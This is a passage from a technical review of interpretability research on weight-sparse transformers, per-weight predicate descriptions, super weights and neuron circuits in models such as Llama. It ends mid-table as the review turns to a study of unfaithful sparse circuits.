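Even in these small models, not every node is monosemantic. On the harder tasks, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though much less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be useful however sparse the weights are, or that the models may be too narrow, because their layers have thousands of units while large SAEs have millions.

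A short description can also miss information in a node's magnitude. To test how much this matters, the researchers restricted each node in a circuit to two values, one low and one high, switching at the midpoint. Many circuits could still do their task, though others could not. For those that could, describing when each node is active is mostly enough. One node in the bracket circuit, however, has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. The values of some key channels rise steadily through the text so that their heads favour recent tokens. These nodes still have short descriptions, but the descriptions must include the value the node takes.

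The two measures of interpretability sometimes conflict. For a model of fixed size, allowing more nonzero weights makes its circuits larger but tends to make its nodes easier to reduce to two values. This suggests that the model with the smallest circuits won't necessarily have the neurons that are easiest to describe, though the results of the two-value test were noisy and the trend may not be real.

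### What it costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, because the hardware can't easily skip the zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and only about 60 trillion in its other units. When the nonzero weights are scattered, most of the fast units' operations are multiplications by zero. The slower units can handle scattered weights, but they finish sooner only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

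The training method needs an update for every weight that could become nonzero in order to decide which weights to keep, so the gradient calculation is as large as in a dense model. AdamW's running averages also take up as much memory as they would without sparsity.

Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but not enough for sparse models to catch up with dense ones, because moving scattered weights around a chip will always take extra wiring and space. In a post about the paper, they call it unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models this way. They mainly hope for a fully interpretable model roughly as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. Researchers might learn from it what to look for in stronger models.

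### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could help to explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' residual streams. There is a pair of bridges after each attention or MLP block, one for each direction. Training adds three terms to the sparse model's usual loss:

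- The translated activations should match the real ones, in both directions.
- If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model takes over from the translated activations, the final predictions should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold when the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

The researchers can then change one channel in the sparse model and translate the change. Suppose the channel has activation $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting one, and $b$ is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel. The dense model's activations change by

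$$\Delta = \alpha\,(a' - a)\,b$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full change.

They tried this on a four-layer dense model. In one test, they gave it a double-quoted string and shifted the sparse model's quote type channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the other test, they used a channel in a second sparse model that was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should all end in a colon. Shifting this channel on a line that ended in `return True` made the dense model more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

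These results are preliminary, as Gao and colleagues say, and cover two hand-picked channels and one small dense model. They also don't describe any neuron or weight in the dense model, because $b$ is a direction across many of its residual channels. The experiment shows that the dense model uses information about quotation marks along that direction, but that model could process the information differently from the sparse model.

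Other evidence suggests that sparse and dense models are alike. Both predict largely the same tokens poorly, and their losses on individual tokens are about as similar as those of two dense models with different random starting points. This could mean only that some tokens are hard for any model. The long lists that cause errors in both kinds are stronger evidence, since such a specific mistake suggests that the dense models also average over the brackets.

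### Attempts to make it cheaper

Since mid-2026, several groups have worked on parts of the cost problem, but none has trained a much larger model with weights as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still say that interpretability becomes hard to preserve at tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) used Gao and colleagues' way of choosing weights in a model with 416 million weights, trained on simple computer-generated proofs. In their sparsest version, 90% of the weights are zero and about 42 million are nonzero. They found that whether two models seem to share a circuit depends heavily on how researchers extract and compare it.

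One option is faster software, such as SNACK, a layer that stores and computes with only the nonzero weights (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026, *Beyond Masked Sparsity*). With 90% of weights at zero, a single large layer trained 3.7 times as fast as a dense one and used 72% less memory. The software works best with small batches of data, and the study didn't test interpretability.

SNACK also wouldn't fit the method of Gao and colleagues without changes. It saves much of its computation by computing gradients only for weights that are already nonzero, but their method needs updates for the zero weights too. In the example with nine weights, SNACK would never have computed the update that changed a zero weight to 0.015. Other training methods search for new connections only occasionally, and it isn't known whether they would produce circuits as small.

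Another option is to start from an existing dense model. Yan and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 Small using 20.6 million tokens of text, and the result matched the loss of a model trained to be sparse from the start, which took 2.9 billion tokens. On two of their four tasks, circuits from the two models were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse hardly affected its answers, so the circuit wasn't necessary for the task.

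Only 68% of the weights in that comparison were zero, and the model had no activation sparsity, so this isn't a fair test of what Gao and colleagues achieved. The decomposition also leaves the neurons of GPT-2 Small in place, and nothing in the method gives each of them a single meaning.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also starts from trained models and makes their attention sparse without raising the original loss. But the method mainly limits which positions attend to which, so it doesn't simplify the neurons or their weights.

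A third option is to give up weight sparsity. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights whose MLP layers receive all their input through a bottleneck. The bottleneck represents the residual stream using a few features from a very large dictionary, much as an SAE does, but the rest of the model must use its output. A simple formula computes each feature's direction from its index, so the model needn't learn or store the dictionary.

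Training a transformer with a feature bottleneck takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability. The largest bottleneck model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that a dense one reached with 3 billion. Its features did at least as well as SAE features on several tests, including how well researchers could use them to steer the model's output. The method takes far less compute than weight sparsity and works at a larger scale, but the short descriptions apply to the features, not to the MLP neurons behind the bottleneck, which are ordinary and have dense weights.

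## Removing one weight at a time to see when it matters

Gao and colleagues chose a task and then looked for the weights responsible for it, which can miss whatever else those weights do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead start by removing a single nonzero weight and finding the positions where the model's predictions change. They then look for a few lines of code that pick out such positions in any text the model might process.

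*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) quotes the project's original goal of writing "a regex or Python function that correctly predicts when this weight matters". (A regex is a search pattern for text.) This is narrower than explaining everything a weight does, but a computer can check the predictions for thousands of weights. Studying weights also avoids the doubt about whether learned components are really part of the model, since a stored weight certainly is.

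### From a missing weight to a predicate

The procedure handles one weight at a time:

1. Set a weight in an MLP layer to zero, and run the intact and the altered model on the same text.
2. Calculate the KL divergence between their predictions at every position, and keep the top positions that together hold 90% of the total.
3. Show these positions to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side. Have it write a Python predicate that covers them, along with a one-line description in English. Collect up to 100 candidates.
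4. For each candidate, run the model with the weight switched on only where the predicate is true, and again with the weight switched on only where it is false.
5. Score the candidates from these two runs and keep the best one.

For example, if removing a weight gave divergences of 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 at five positions and zero everywhere else, the language model would be shown only the first three positions.

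Step 4 makes this test stricter than most tests of neuron descriptions, because the predicate determines where the weight operates, and the model's loss shows whether those are the right places.

### Recovery and inverse

Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where predicate $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss with it restored only where $f$ is false. Then

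$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight works only at the predicate's positions. Inverse is the share that disappears when it works everywhere else. A good predicate has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the weaker of the two results:

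$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose the four versions of a model have these losses:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact | 2.3400 |
| Weight removed everywhere | 2.3410 |
| Weight restored where the predicate is true | 2.3401 |
| Weight restored where the predicate is false | 2.3408 |

Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the predicate is true leaves 0.0001 of that increase, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the predicate is false leaves 0.0008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and one minus inverse (0.8), which is 0.8.

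Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75 and is true at some positions, but no more than half. They call the share of positions where a predicate is true its coverage.

The cap on coverage limits what guessing can achieve. Suppose a predicate is true at a random 40% of positions. Restoring the weight there undoes about 40% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes about 60%. Recovery is 0.4, inverse is 0.6, and the score is 0.4. A random predicate with coverage $p$ therefore scores

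$$\min(p,\ 1 - (1 - p)) = p$$

on average, and the cap keeps $p$ at or below 0.5. A lucky guess can still do better if a weight matters at very few positions. If one position accounted for 80% of the damage, a random predicate with a coverage of 0.5 would have an even chance of including it, and would then score about 0.9. With 100 candidates per weight, luck of this kind is a real risk, so the predicates need testing on new text.

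### What the score rewards

Inverse doesn't guard against predicates that are too broad, although the paper presents it that way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim themselves point out that "always true" gets a perfect result, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. If removing a weight at one position affected only the prediction at that position, recovery and inverse would always add up to 1, and inverse would add no information. In the paper's printed examples, the sums range from 0.98 to 1.06.

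Only the coverage cap protects against broad predicates, because restoring a weight where it does nothing doesn't lower the score. The weight whose predicate is true on `import` and `from` has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so the predicate accounts for all of the weight's effect. But "the token is a lower-case word" would score equally well, provided it held at no more than half of all positions.

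The score therefore behaves like recall, and would pass the missing labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues but fail their extra labels test. The language model usually writes a fairly specific description because it is shown only positions where the weight matters, but the scoring doesn't require the description to be specific.

The score can also be higher for a predicate that covers only part of a weight's role. Removing a weight usually makes some predictions worse and others better, and $L_\varnothing - L_0$ is the net effect. Suppose a weight lowers the loss by 0.0012 at some positions and raises it by 0.0002 at others. A predicate that covers all of these positions has a recovery of 1, but one that covers only the helpful positions has a recovery of 1.2. One of the published weights, which matters on the word "as", has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim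 treat recoveries above 1 as unreliable when the weight's total effect is tiny. For other weights, the highest-scoring predicate may describe only the positions where the weight helps, rather than all the positions where it matters.

### Results for four models

The study covers two weight-sparse models and two dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained the first sparse model, the Python model, with about 99% of its weights at zero. The second sparse model, with about 98% of its weights at zero, and a dense model with the same architecture come from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Both were trained on a collection of simple stories. The other dense model, Pythia-70m, is a small language model trained on a broad mixture of English text and code.

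For each model, the researchers cut the test text into 12 slices. The language model sees only one slice, and the best candidate on that slice becomes the weight's predicate. The researchers use a second slice for a single held-out test and the other ten to compute what the paper calls the robust rate, which counts a weight only if its average score clearly passes and is reliably better than that of a weight with no good description.

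| Model | Same text | One held-out slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, sparse | 37.3 ± 3.9% | 35.3 ± 3.9% | 15.0 ± 1.7% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4 ± 1.5% | 17.2 ± 1.4% | 9.6 ± 1.1% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2 ± 1.4% | 9.0 ± 1.2% | 1.5 ± 0.6% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 ± 0.9% | 5.0 ± 0.6% | 0.4 ± 0.3% |

The figures after ± are standard errors. All rates are shares of the nonzero MLP weights that the researchers sampled, not of all weights.

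Testing on a single held-out slice overstates how many weights have a description, because some weights pass by luck. The stricter test removes about half of the successes in the sparse models and nearly all of them in the dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also measured how much of the variation in scores between weights persists when the test text changes. It was 85% to 90% for the sparse models but only 47% for Pythia, so much of the apparent difference between Pythia's weights is noise.

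Readers may come across other figures for the same study. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML workshop version, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates on one held-out slice. The abstract of the full paper gives 12% to 31% for sparse models. That range matches none of the three columns, and the paper doesn't include its source. The robust rates are the safest to quote.

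The stricter test may not explain all of the drop from 35.3% to 15.0% in the Python model. If the standard errors are ordinary sampling errors, they imply about 150 weights in the first two columns and about 440 in the third, so the columns probably don't cover the same weights. But chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

### Weights that matter more are easier to describe

Removing a single weight changes the loss very little in all four models. The change ranges from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, depending on the weight. The Python model's loss on its test text is 2.34, so a change of 0.0001 is about 0.004% of the total. Measured changes below 0.000001 are mostly numerical noise.

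In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 have a robust predicate. The dense models have very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia sample contains none.

Tiny effects complicate the comparison, because the recovery of a weight with a tiny effect is one small number divided by another and varies a lot from slice to slice. The robust test requires a stable score, so a weight in a dense model could fail because it has no short description or because its effect is too faint to test one. Pythia's 0.4% measures how often this procedure can confirm a description, and the true share of describable weights could be higher.

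When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, the sparse models still had higher rates, so the small effects can't be the whole explanation.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, met the same difficulty in a one-layer dense transformer. They removed connections one at a time and measured the change in loss. These were calculated connections between tokens, learned features and outputs, like the ones between concepts in toy models of superposition, rather than stored weights. Even so, a single connection typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so they averaged over about a billion tokens to estimate whether a typical connection helped overall.

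Some connections only made the model's predictions worse. The largest connection from the token "IN" to the model's output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A predicate could describe exactly when this connection changes the predictions, but the change would be a side effect of storing too much in too little space. In a random sample, slightly less than half of the connections improved predictions on average.

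This result is a reason to expect that many weights in dense models have no sensible description, however much data researchers collect. But it comes from a very small model and a different kind of weight.

### The choice of language model

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the predicates for the main results. When the researchers repeated the study on the same weights with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the share that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points. Stronger language models found more good predicates.

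That spread is as large as the gap between the Python model and Pythia on a single held-out slice. So a figure such as "15% of this model's weights are interpretable" depends partly on Gemini. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the sparse models did better with every language model and at every threshold the researchers tried.

The rates for sparse models rose as the researchers collected more candidates per weight and levelled off by about 100. The rates for dense models stayed low up to 150 candidates, so more candidates of the same kind would probably not raise them.

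### What weights add to a neuron's description

The digit neuron in the Python model is a simple case. Its nine input weights divide up numbers by length, though a few are less specific. At least one weight has an effect below 0.00001, so its score isn't very meaningful.

A neuron in the sparse story model has more varied inputs. It fires on verbs of speech, such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". It has 86 nonzero input weights, but only 20 had effects large enough to study on 5,000 passages. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted these 20 into five groups:

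| Group | Weights | Their predicates cover |
|---|---|---|
| Speech verbs, raising the neuron's input | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered", "shouted" |
| Mental verbs, lowering it | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Modal verbs, lowering it | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Specific words | 3 | "as", "called out", a verb of physical action |

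A list of passages that make the neuron fire would show only the first group clearly. "Thought" and "said" appear in similar places in a story, and separate weights are apparently necessary to keep the neuron from firing on "thought". These weights resemble the third weight of the made-up digit neuron, which mattered only when that neuron did not fire.

The grouping is partly a matter of judgement. The weight for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, so its predicate fails the test by a wide margin. The researchers included it because its role fits the others.

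Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's account of the punctuation weights is also doubtful. The neuron's most negative inputs occur on "is" and "are". They attribute much of this to the punctuation weights, since "is" and "are" often come a word or two after a comma or full stop in these stories. But an MLP neuron works on each position separately, so a weight's effect at the comma can't change the neuron's input at the next word. If attention has carried information about the comma forward, the weight would also matter at "is", which the predicate leaves out.

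Even a neuron with an obvious role can have weights that lack a good predicate. The paper shows seven input weights for two neurons in the Python model, one that fires on double quotation marks and one that fires on single ones. Five of the weights score above 0.9, and the other two score 0.34 and 0.00. The language model's description of the weight that scores 0.00, "inside double-quoted span", sounds reasonable despite its score.

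### A weight that depends on earlier tokens

Another weight in the Python model matters at positions inside an open string, where it keeps the model from closing the string too early. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so a rule that uses only the current token can't identify these positions.

The best predicate about the current token alone scored −0.98, but the best predicate that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83, which passes. Whether the weight counts as interpretable therefore depends on which predicates its description can use.

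The size of the jump is a little misleading, because the −0.98 reflects bad candidates as well as the limits of single-token rules. That score means that restoring the weight at the predicate's positions left the model roughly twice as badly off as removing the weight entirely. A useless predicate, true only at one position where the weight does nothing, would have scored about 0. The basic point still holds, because no single-token rule could have worked well.

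A predicate with an eight-token window can't be used to tell whether a position lies inside a string if that depends on a quotation mark 50 tokens earlier. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no predicates that track this kind of information across a whole text.

### Where a weight acts and where it matters

A more general problem is that a weight can act at one position and change the prediction at another. In the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, an attention head copies the type of quotation mark from the start of the string to the end. Removing a weight that feeds the neuron recording this type changes the predictions at the end of the string, so the language model is given those positions.

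The language model would naturally write a predicate such as "the string is about to close". Step 4 would then restore the weight at the end of the string, where it has no effect, instead of at the start, where it matters, so recovery would be near zero. The correct predicate is "a quotation mark that opens a string", which the language model would have to infer from the surrounding tokens.

The procedure therefore works best for weights whose effects stay at one position. It probably undercounts early-layer weights whose effects travel through attention, which would lower the rates for all four models.

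The context window can inflate a predicate's score because it includes the eight tokens *after* each position, which aren't available to the model when it makes its prediction. Suppose a weight always promotes "s" after a noun. This improves the prediction when "s" comes next and worsens it otherwise. A predicate that checks whether the next token is "s" would pick out only the helpful cases and score very well, even though the weight acts the same way after every noun. One published description refers to the next token, although its code checks the current one. The paper doesn't say whether any predicates check later tokens.

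### How informative the predicates are

Even a predicate that passes the test describes only *when* a weight matters. A reader who knows that a weight matters on `import` and `from` still doesn't know whether it makes the name of a library more likely or a bracket less likely. To find out, someone has to look at the neuron's writing vector and at which probabilities change.

Most predicates are simple, typically checking whether the current token is a digit or belongs to a short list. A minority check a neighbouring token, and very few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. The median length is 186 characters for the Python model and 229 for Pythia, so longer predicates don't explain the sparse models' higher rates.

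Some of the lists have no obvious theme, such as a predicate that is true if the token is "th", "ode" or "b". This predicate is short, testable and possibly correct on new text, but it doesn't identify a concept. Testing on held-out text can't filter out such lists because the same tokens recur, especially in the Python model, which has a small vocabulary. On the other hand, a weight would fail if no short test could express its best description, such as "mentions of a person".

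The English descriptions need separate checking, because the test covers only the code. One predicate for a Pythia weight passes with a score of 0.79, but its English name, "technical and structured delimiters", is wrong. Its code returns true for any comma, full stop, double quotation mark, opening brace or backslash, and the paper's example is a phrase from ordinary prose.

The four models are also hard to compare directly because they differ in size, vocabulary and training text, and Python code may be easier to describe with Python predicates than English is. The two story models provide the best evidence because they share an architecture and a training set. The robust rate is 9.6% for the story model with sparse weights and 1.5% for the one without.

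The fraction of nonzero weights that have a good predicate doesn't show how many such weights there are. If the sparse story model has two nonzero weights for every 100 in the dense one, it has about 0.2 weights with a good predicate for every 1.5 in the dense model. So the dense model has more weights with a good predicate. But it also has many more without one, about 98.5 for every 1.8 in the sparse model, and someone trying to understand the whole network has to deal with those too.

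Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of a sparse model's weights have a description. This is true but not very informative. In the Python model, 99% of the weights are zero, and adding the 15% of nonzero weights that pass raises the total only to 99.15%.

The Python model's rates might have been higher on simpler code. Its original training data isn't public, so the researchers used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The model predicts CodeParrot far better than English stories, with a loss of 2.34 against 3.70. But when Lin and colleagues built Neuronpedia's pages for the model, they found that existing Python collections contain comments, names and strings with words the model never learned. They simplified the code because the neurons' strongest activations on such text were hard to interpret. No one has tested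 the predicates for any of the four models on text from a different source, where many descriptions of neurons failed.

### Super weights

A few weights in dense models have enormous effects. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single "super weight" can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Llama-7B has just one such weight, according to Apple's *the super weight*. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

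Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models by zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-1B, which has two, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663. For five other models they had no list, so they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Super weights are distinguished by the extreme activations they cause, so a search by size alone can miss them.

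In Llama-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 in layer 1 to residual channel 2533. Li, Jiang and colleagues (*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, 2026) found the same neuron and channel while studying why attention heads attend so heavily to the first token. The neuron fires very strongly on the first token and hardly at all on later ones. Its writing vector sends most of that signal into a few channels, including 2533, and the extreme value there makes attention heads in later layers attend to the first token.

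Together, these studies suggest that "at the first token" is a short description of when this weight acts. "At a token that has attended only to itself" might be better, because when Li and colleagues stopped a later token from attending to anything before it, the tokens after it began to attend heavily to it too. There is also some evidence about the weight's effect on the output. According to Apple, removing a super weight makes very common words, such as "the", much more likely and more meaningful words less likely.

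A super weight is a rare exception, one of almost seven billion weights in Llama-2-7B, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's procedure might not even find its description. Removing the weight spoils predictions throughout the text, so the affected positions would have nothing in common, and a language model given those positions would be unlikely to mention the first token in its description.

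## Whether described neurons account for a model's behaviour

An accurate description of a neuron does not show that the model depends on it, and the model may also depend on neurons that nobody can describe. To connect descriptions with behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that carries out one task. They test it by switching off the model's other units, and then by switching off the circuit instead.

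### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues score a circuit with a number $m$ that measures how strongly the model's output favours the right answer. After "The parents", for example, $m$ could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". They compare four versions of the model: intact ($M$), with only the circuit on ($C$), with only the circuit off ($\bar C$), and with every unit off ($\varnothing$). Turning a unit off means fixing it at its average value.

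$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose $m$ is 5 for the intact model, 1 with everything off, 4.6 with only the circuit on, and 1.8 with only the circuit off. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.8/4, or 0.2. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Despite its name, completeness is better when it is lower, because it measures how much of the ability remains without the circuit.

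A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. For example, three neurons may be enough to predict a word, but the model may still predict it almost as strongly without them, which means other neurons can predict it too. Korznikov and colleagues note that faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the units outside the circuit mostly make the right answer less likely.

### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

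Many researchers turned to SAEs because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far too many neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". For each kind, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, each pair having one singular and one plural subject. They then kept the highest-ranked units and tested them on 40 new pairs.

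Part of the problem was that earlier studies had counted the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as neurons. These entries are contributions to residual channels. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead, circuits of the same quality were about 100 times smaller. They found a similar difference in two Gemma models.

The neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did, until the researchers changed the ranking method. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves each activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. The replacement, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants, so that attention shares, for instance, stay at the values they have on the sentence in question. A single gradient calculation then gives every neuron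 a score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the sentence and $v(x')$ is its activation on the version with the other kind of subject. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as SAE features. A neuron used at two positions is counted twice, so the number of different neurons, out of Llama's 458,752, may be even lower.

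Two hundred neurons are a tiny share of the model, but they are too many for a short account of how it chooses a verb. When the researchers also selected connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 0.8. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The neurons' existing descriptions don't always explain their role. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 scored highest at the subject in sentences like the one about secretaries. The automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues focus on the Portuguese word "podem" for its positive side and on "direct references to objects or concepts" for its negative side. Arora and colleagues read the passages themselves and found that the negative side responds to plural subjects in English, such as "they". The positive side seems to respond to plural forms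 of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. So this neuron plausibly has a short description that explains its role, but someone relying on the automatic ones could easily miss it.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with high scores on this question. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

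They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes were consistent with the groups' names. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

One neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a large effect by itself. In a set of 50 questions about state capitals, scaling its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had found no task in GPT-2 XL where changing one neuron changed the answer as predicted, but that study didn't choose neurons by their effect on the answer.

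This is good evidence that some describable neurons take part in the reasoning, but weaker evidence that they account for most of it, since the researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense. Even some of these descriptions fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". The researchers also left out 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced, because these seemed to provide no information about the particular task, though the model may still need them.

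An earlier study found similar groups in another model using cross-layer transcoders. These are learned substitutes for MLP layers, and their features can write to several later layers. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, at least in a toy model with a known mechanism. A circuit made of the model's own neurons avoids this risk because it contains no substitute.

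### Describing groups automatically

*ADAG* automates the sorting and describing that Arora and colleagues did by hand:

1. For each neuron in the circuit, calculate how much each token of the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token.
2. Put neurons in the same group if both sets of numbers are similar.
3. Have a language model write up to 20 descriptions of what activates each group and 20 of what the group does to the output. Keep the one of each kind that best predicts the numbers.

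The second step combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, so one high value can't make up for a low one. If two neurons respond to nearly the same tokens (similarity 0.9) but have different effects (0.1), their combined similarity is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

The first step uses the whole prompt because the text right before a neuron fires often doesn't explain why it fired. In a test on randomly chosen Llama neurons, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the firing only in the first three layers.

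On eight groups of neurons that people had put together for the Dallas question, the language model's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. These scores are correlations on the same prompts that the language model was given when writing the descriptions. They show that a description fits a group's behaviour on questions about capitals, but the same neurons may respond to quite different things in other text.

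The researchers also ran the whole process on the capitals questions, with 64 groups, and set each group to zero in turn.

| Group at zero | Most likely answers to the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

All three changes match the descriptions. But removing most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers, so this test can't confirm what those groups do.

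### How much small groups cover

Agreement and state capitals are tasks that researchers picked. Shilov and colleagues, who found Llama's six neurons for words after "an", let the data suggest the tasks instead. They looked for neurons that are repeatedly important together across ten million passages and got thousands of groups of up to 128 neurons. A group explains part of a prediction on a new passage if it passes three tests in the layers under study:

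- Setting the group to zero changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, apart from a few that rank among the most important for more than 20% of passages, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping only the group and those few neurons changes it by at most 0.2.

The second test is necessary because some layers hardly matter for some predictions, and any group would then seem sufficient.

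Many of the groups have an obvious role. Nine neurons help choose between "is" and "are" after "there", and eight help add numbers. Another seven let the model repeat a file name, "Delta.exe", from earlier in the text.

Yet only 10.3% of new passages had a group that passed for even one layer, so for about nine in ten predictions, no known small group of neurons accounts for even one layer's part. The share with a passing group was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve of Llama's 32. The search may have missed groups, so the true share could be higher. But a passage counts if any group passes for any combination of its layers, so some may count by chance.

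### What removing a group proves

In an example published by the interpretability company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" at 91%. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. The study used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

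In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The same 12 also mattered on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly constant, typically around 2.5 in size and within about 0.1 of their average. So the model relies on a steady signal from these neurons. Zeroing them removed that signal, and there is no evidence that it also removed facts about particular capitals.

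In the second experiment, Yavuz ran three small models on two-step riddles, but replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those they had on a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, "Simba" in this example. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect.

Switching the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. Four were enough for the Lion King riddle in one model, and seven and eight in the other two. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. Copying in activations from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the preference for the right answer,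 so part of the effect comes from disrupting the model. It would therefore be too strong to say that a group of neurons represents Simba, even if it reliably makes the model produce the word.

### Readable circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' pruning experiments on four two-layer models trained on simple stories.

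| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
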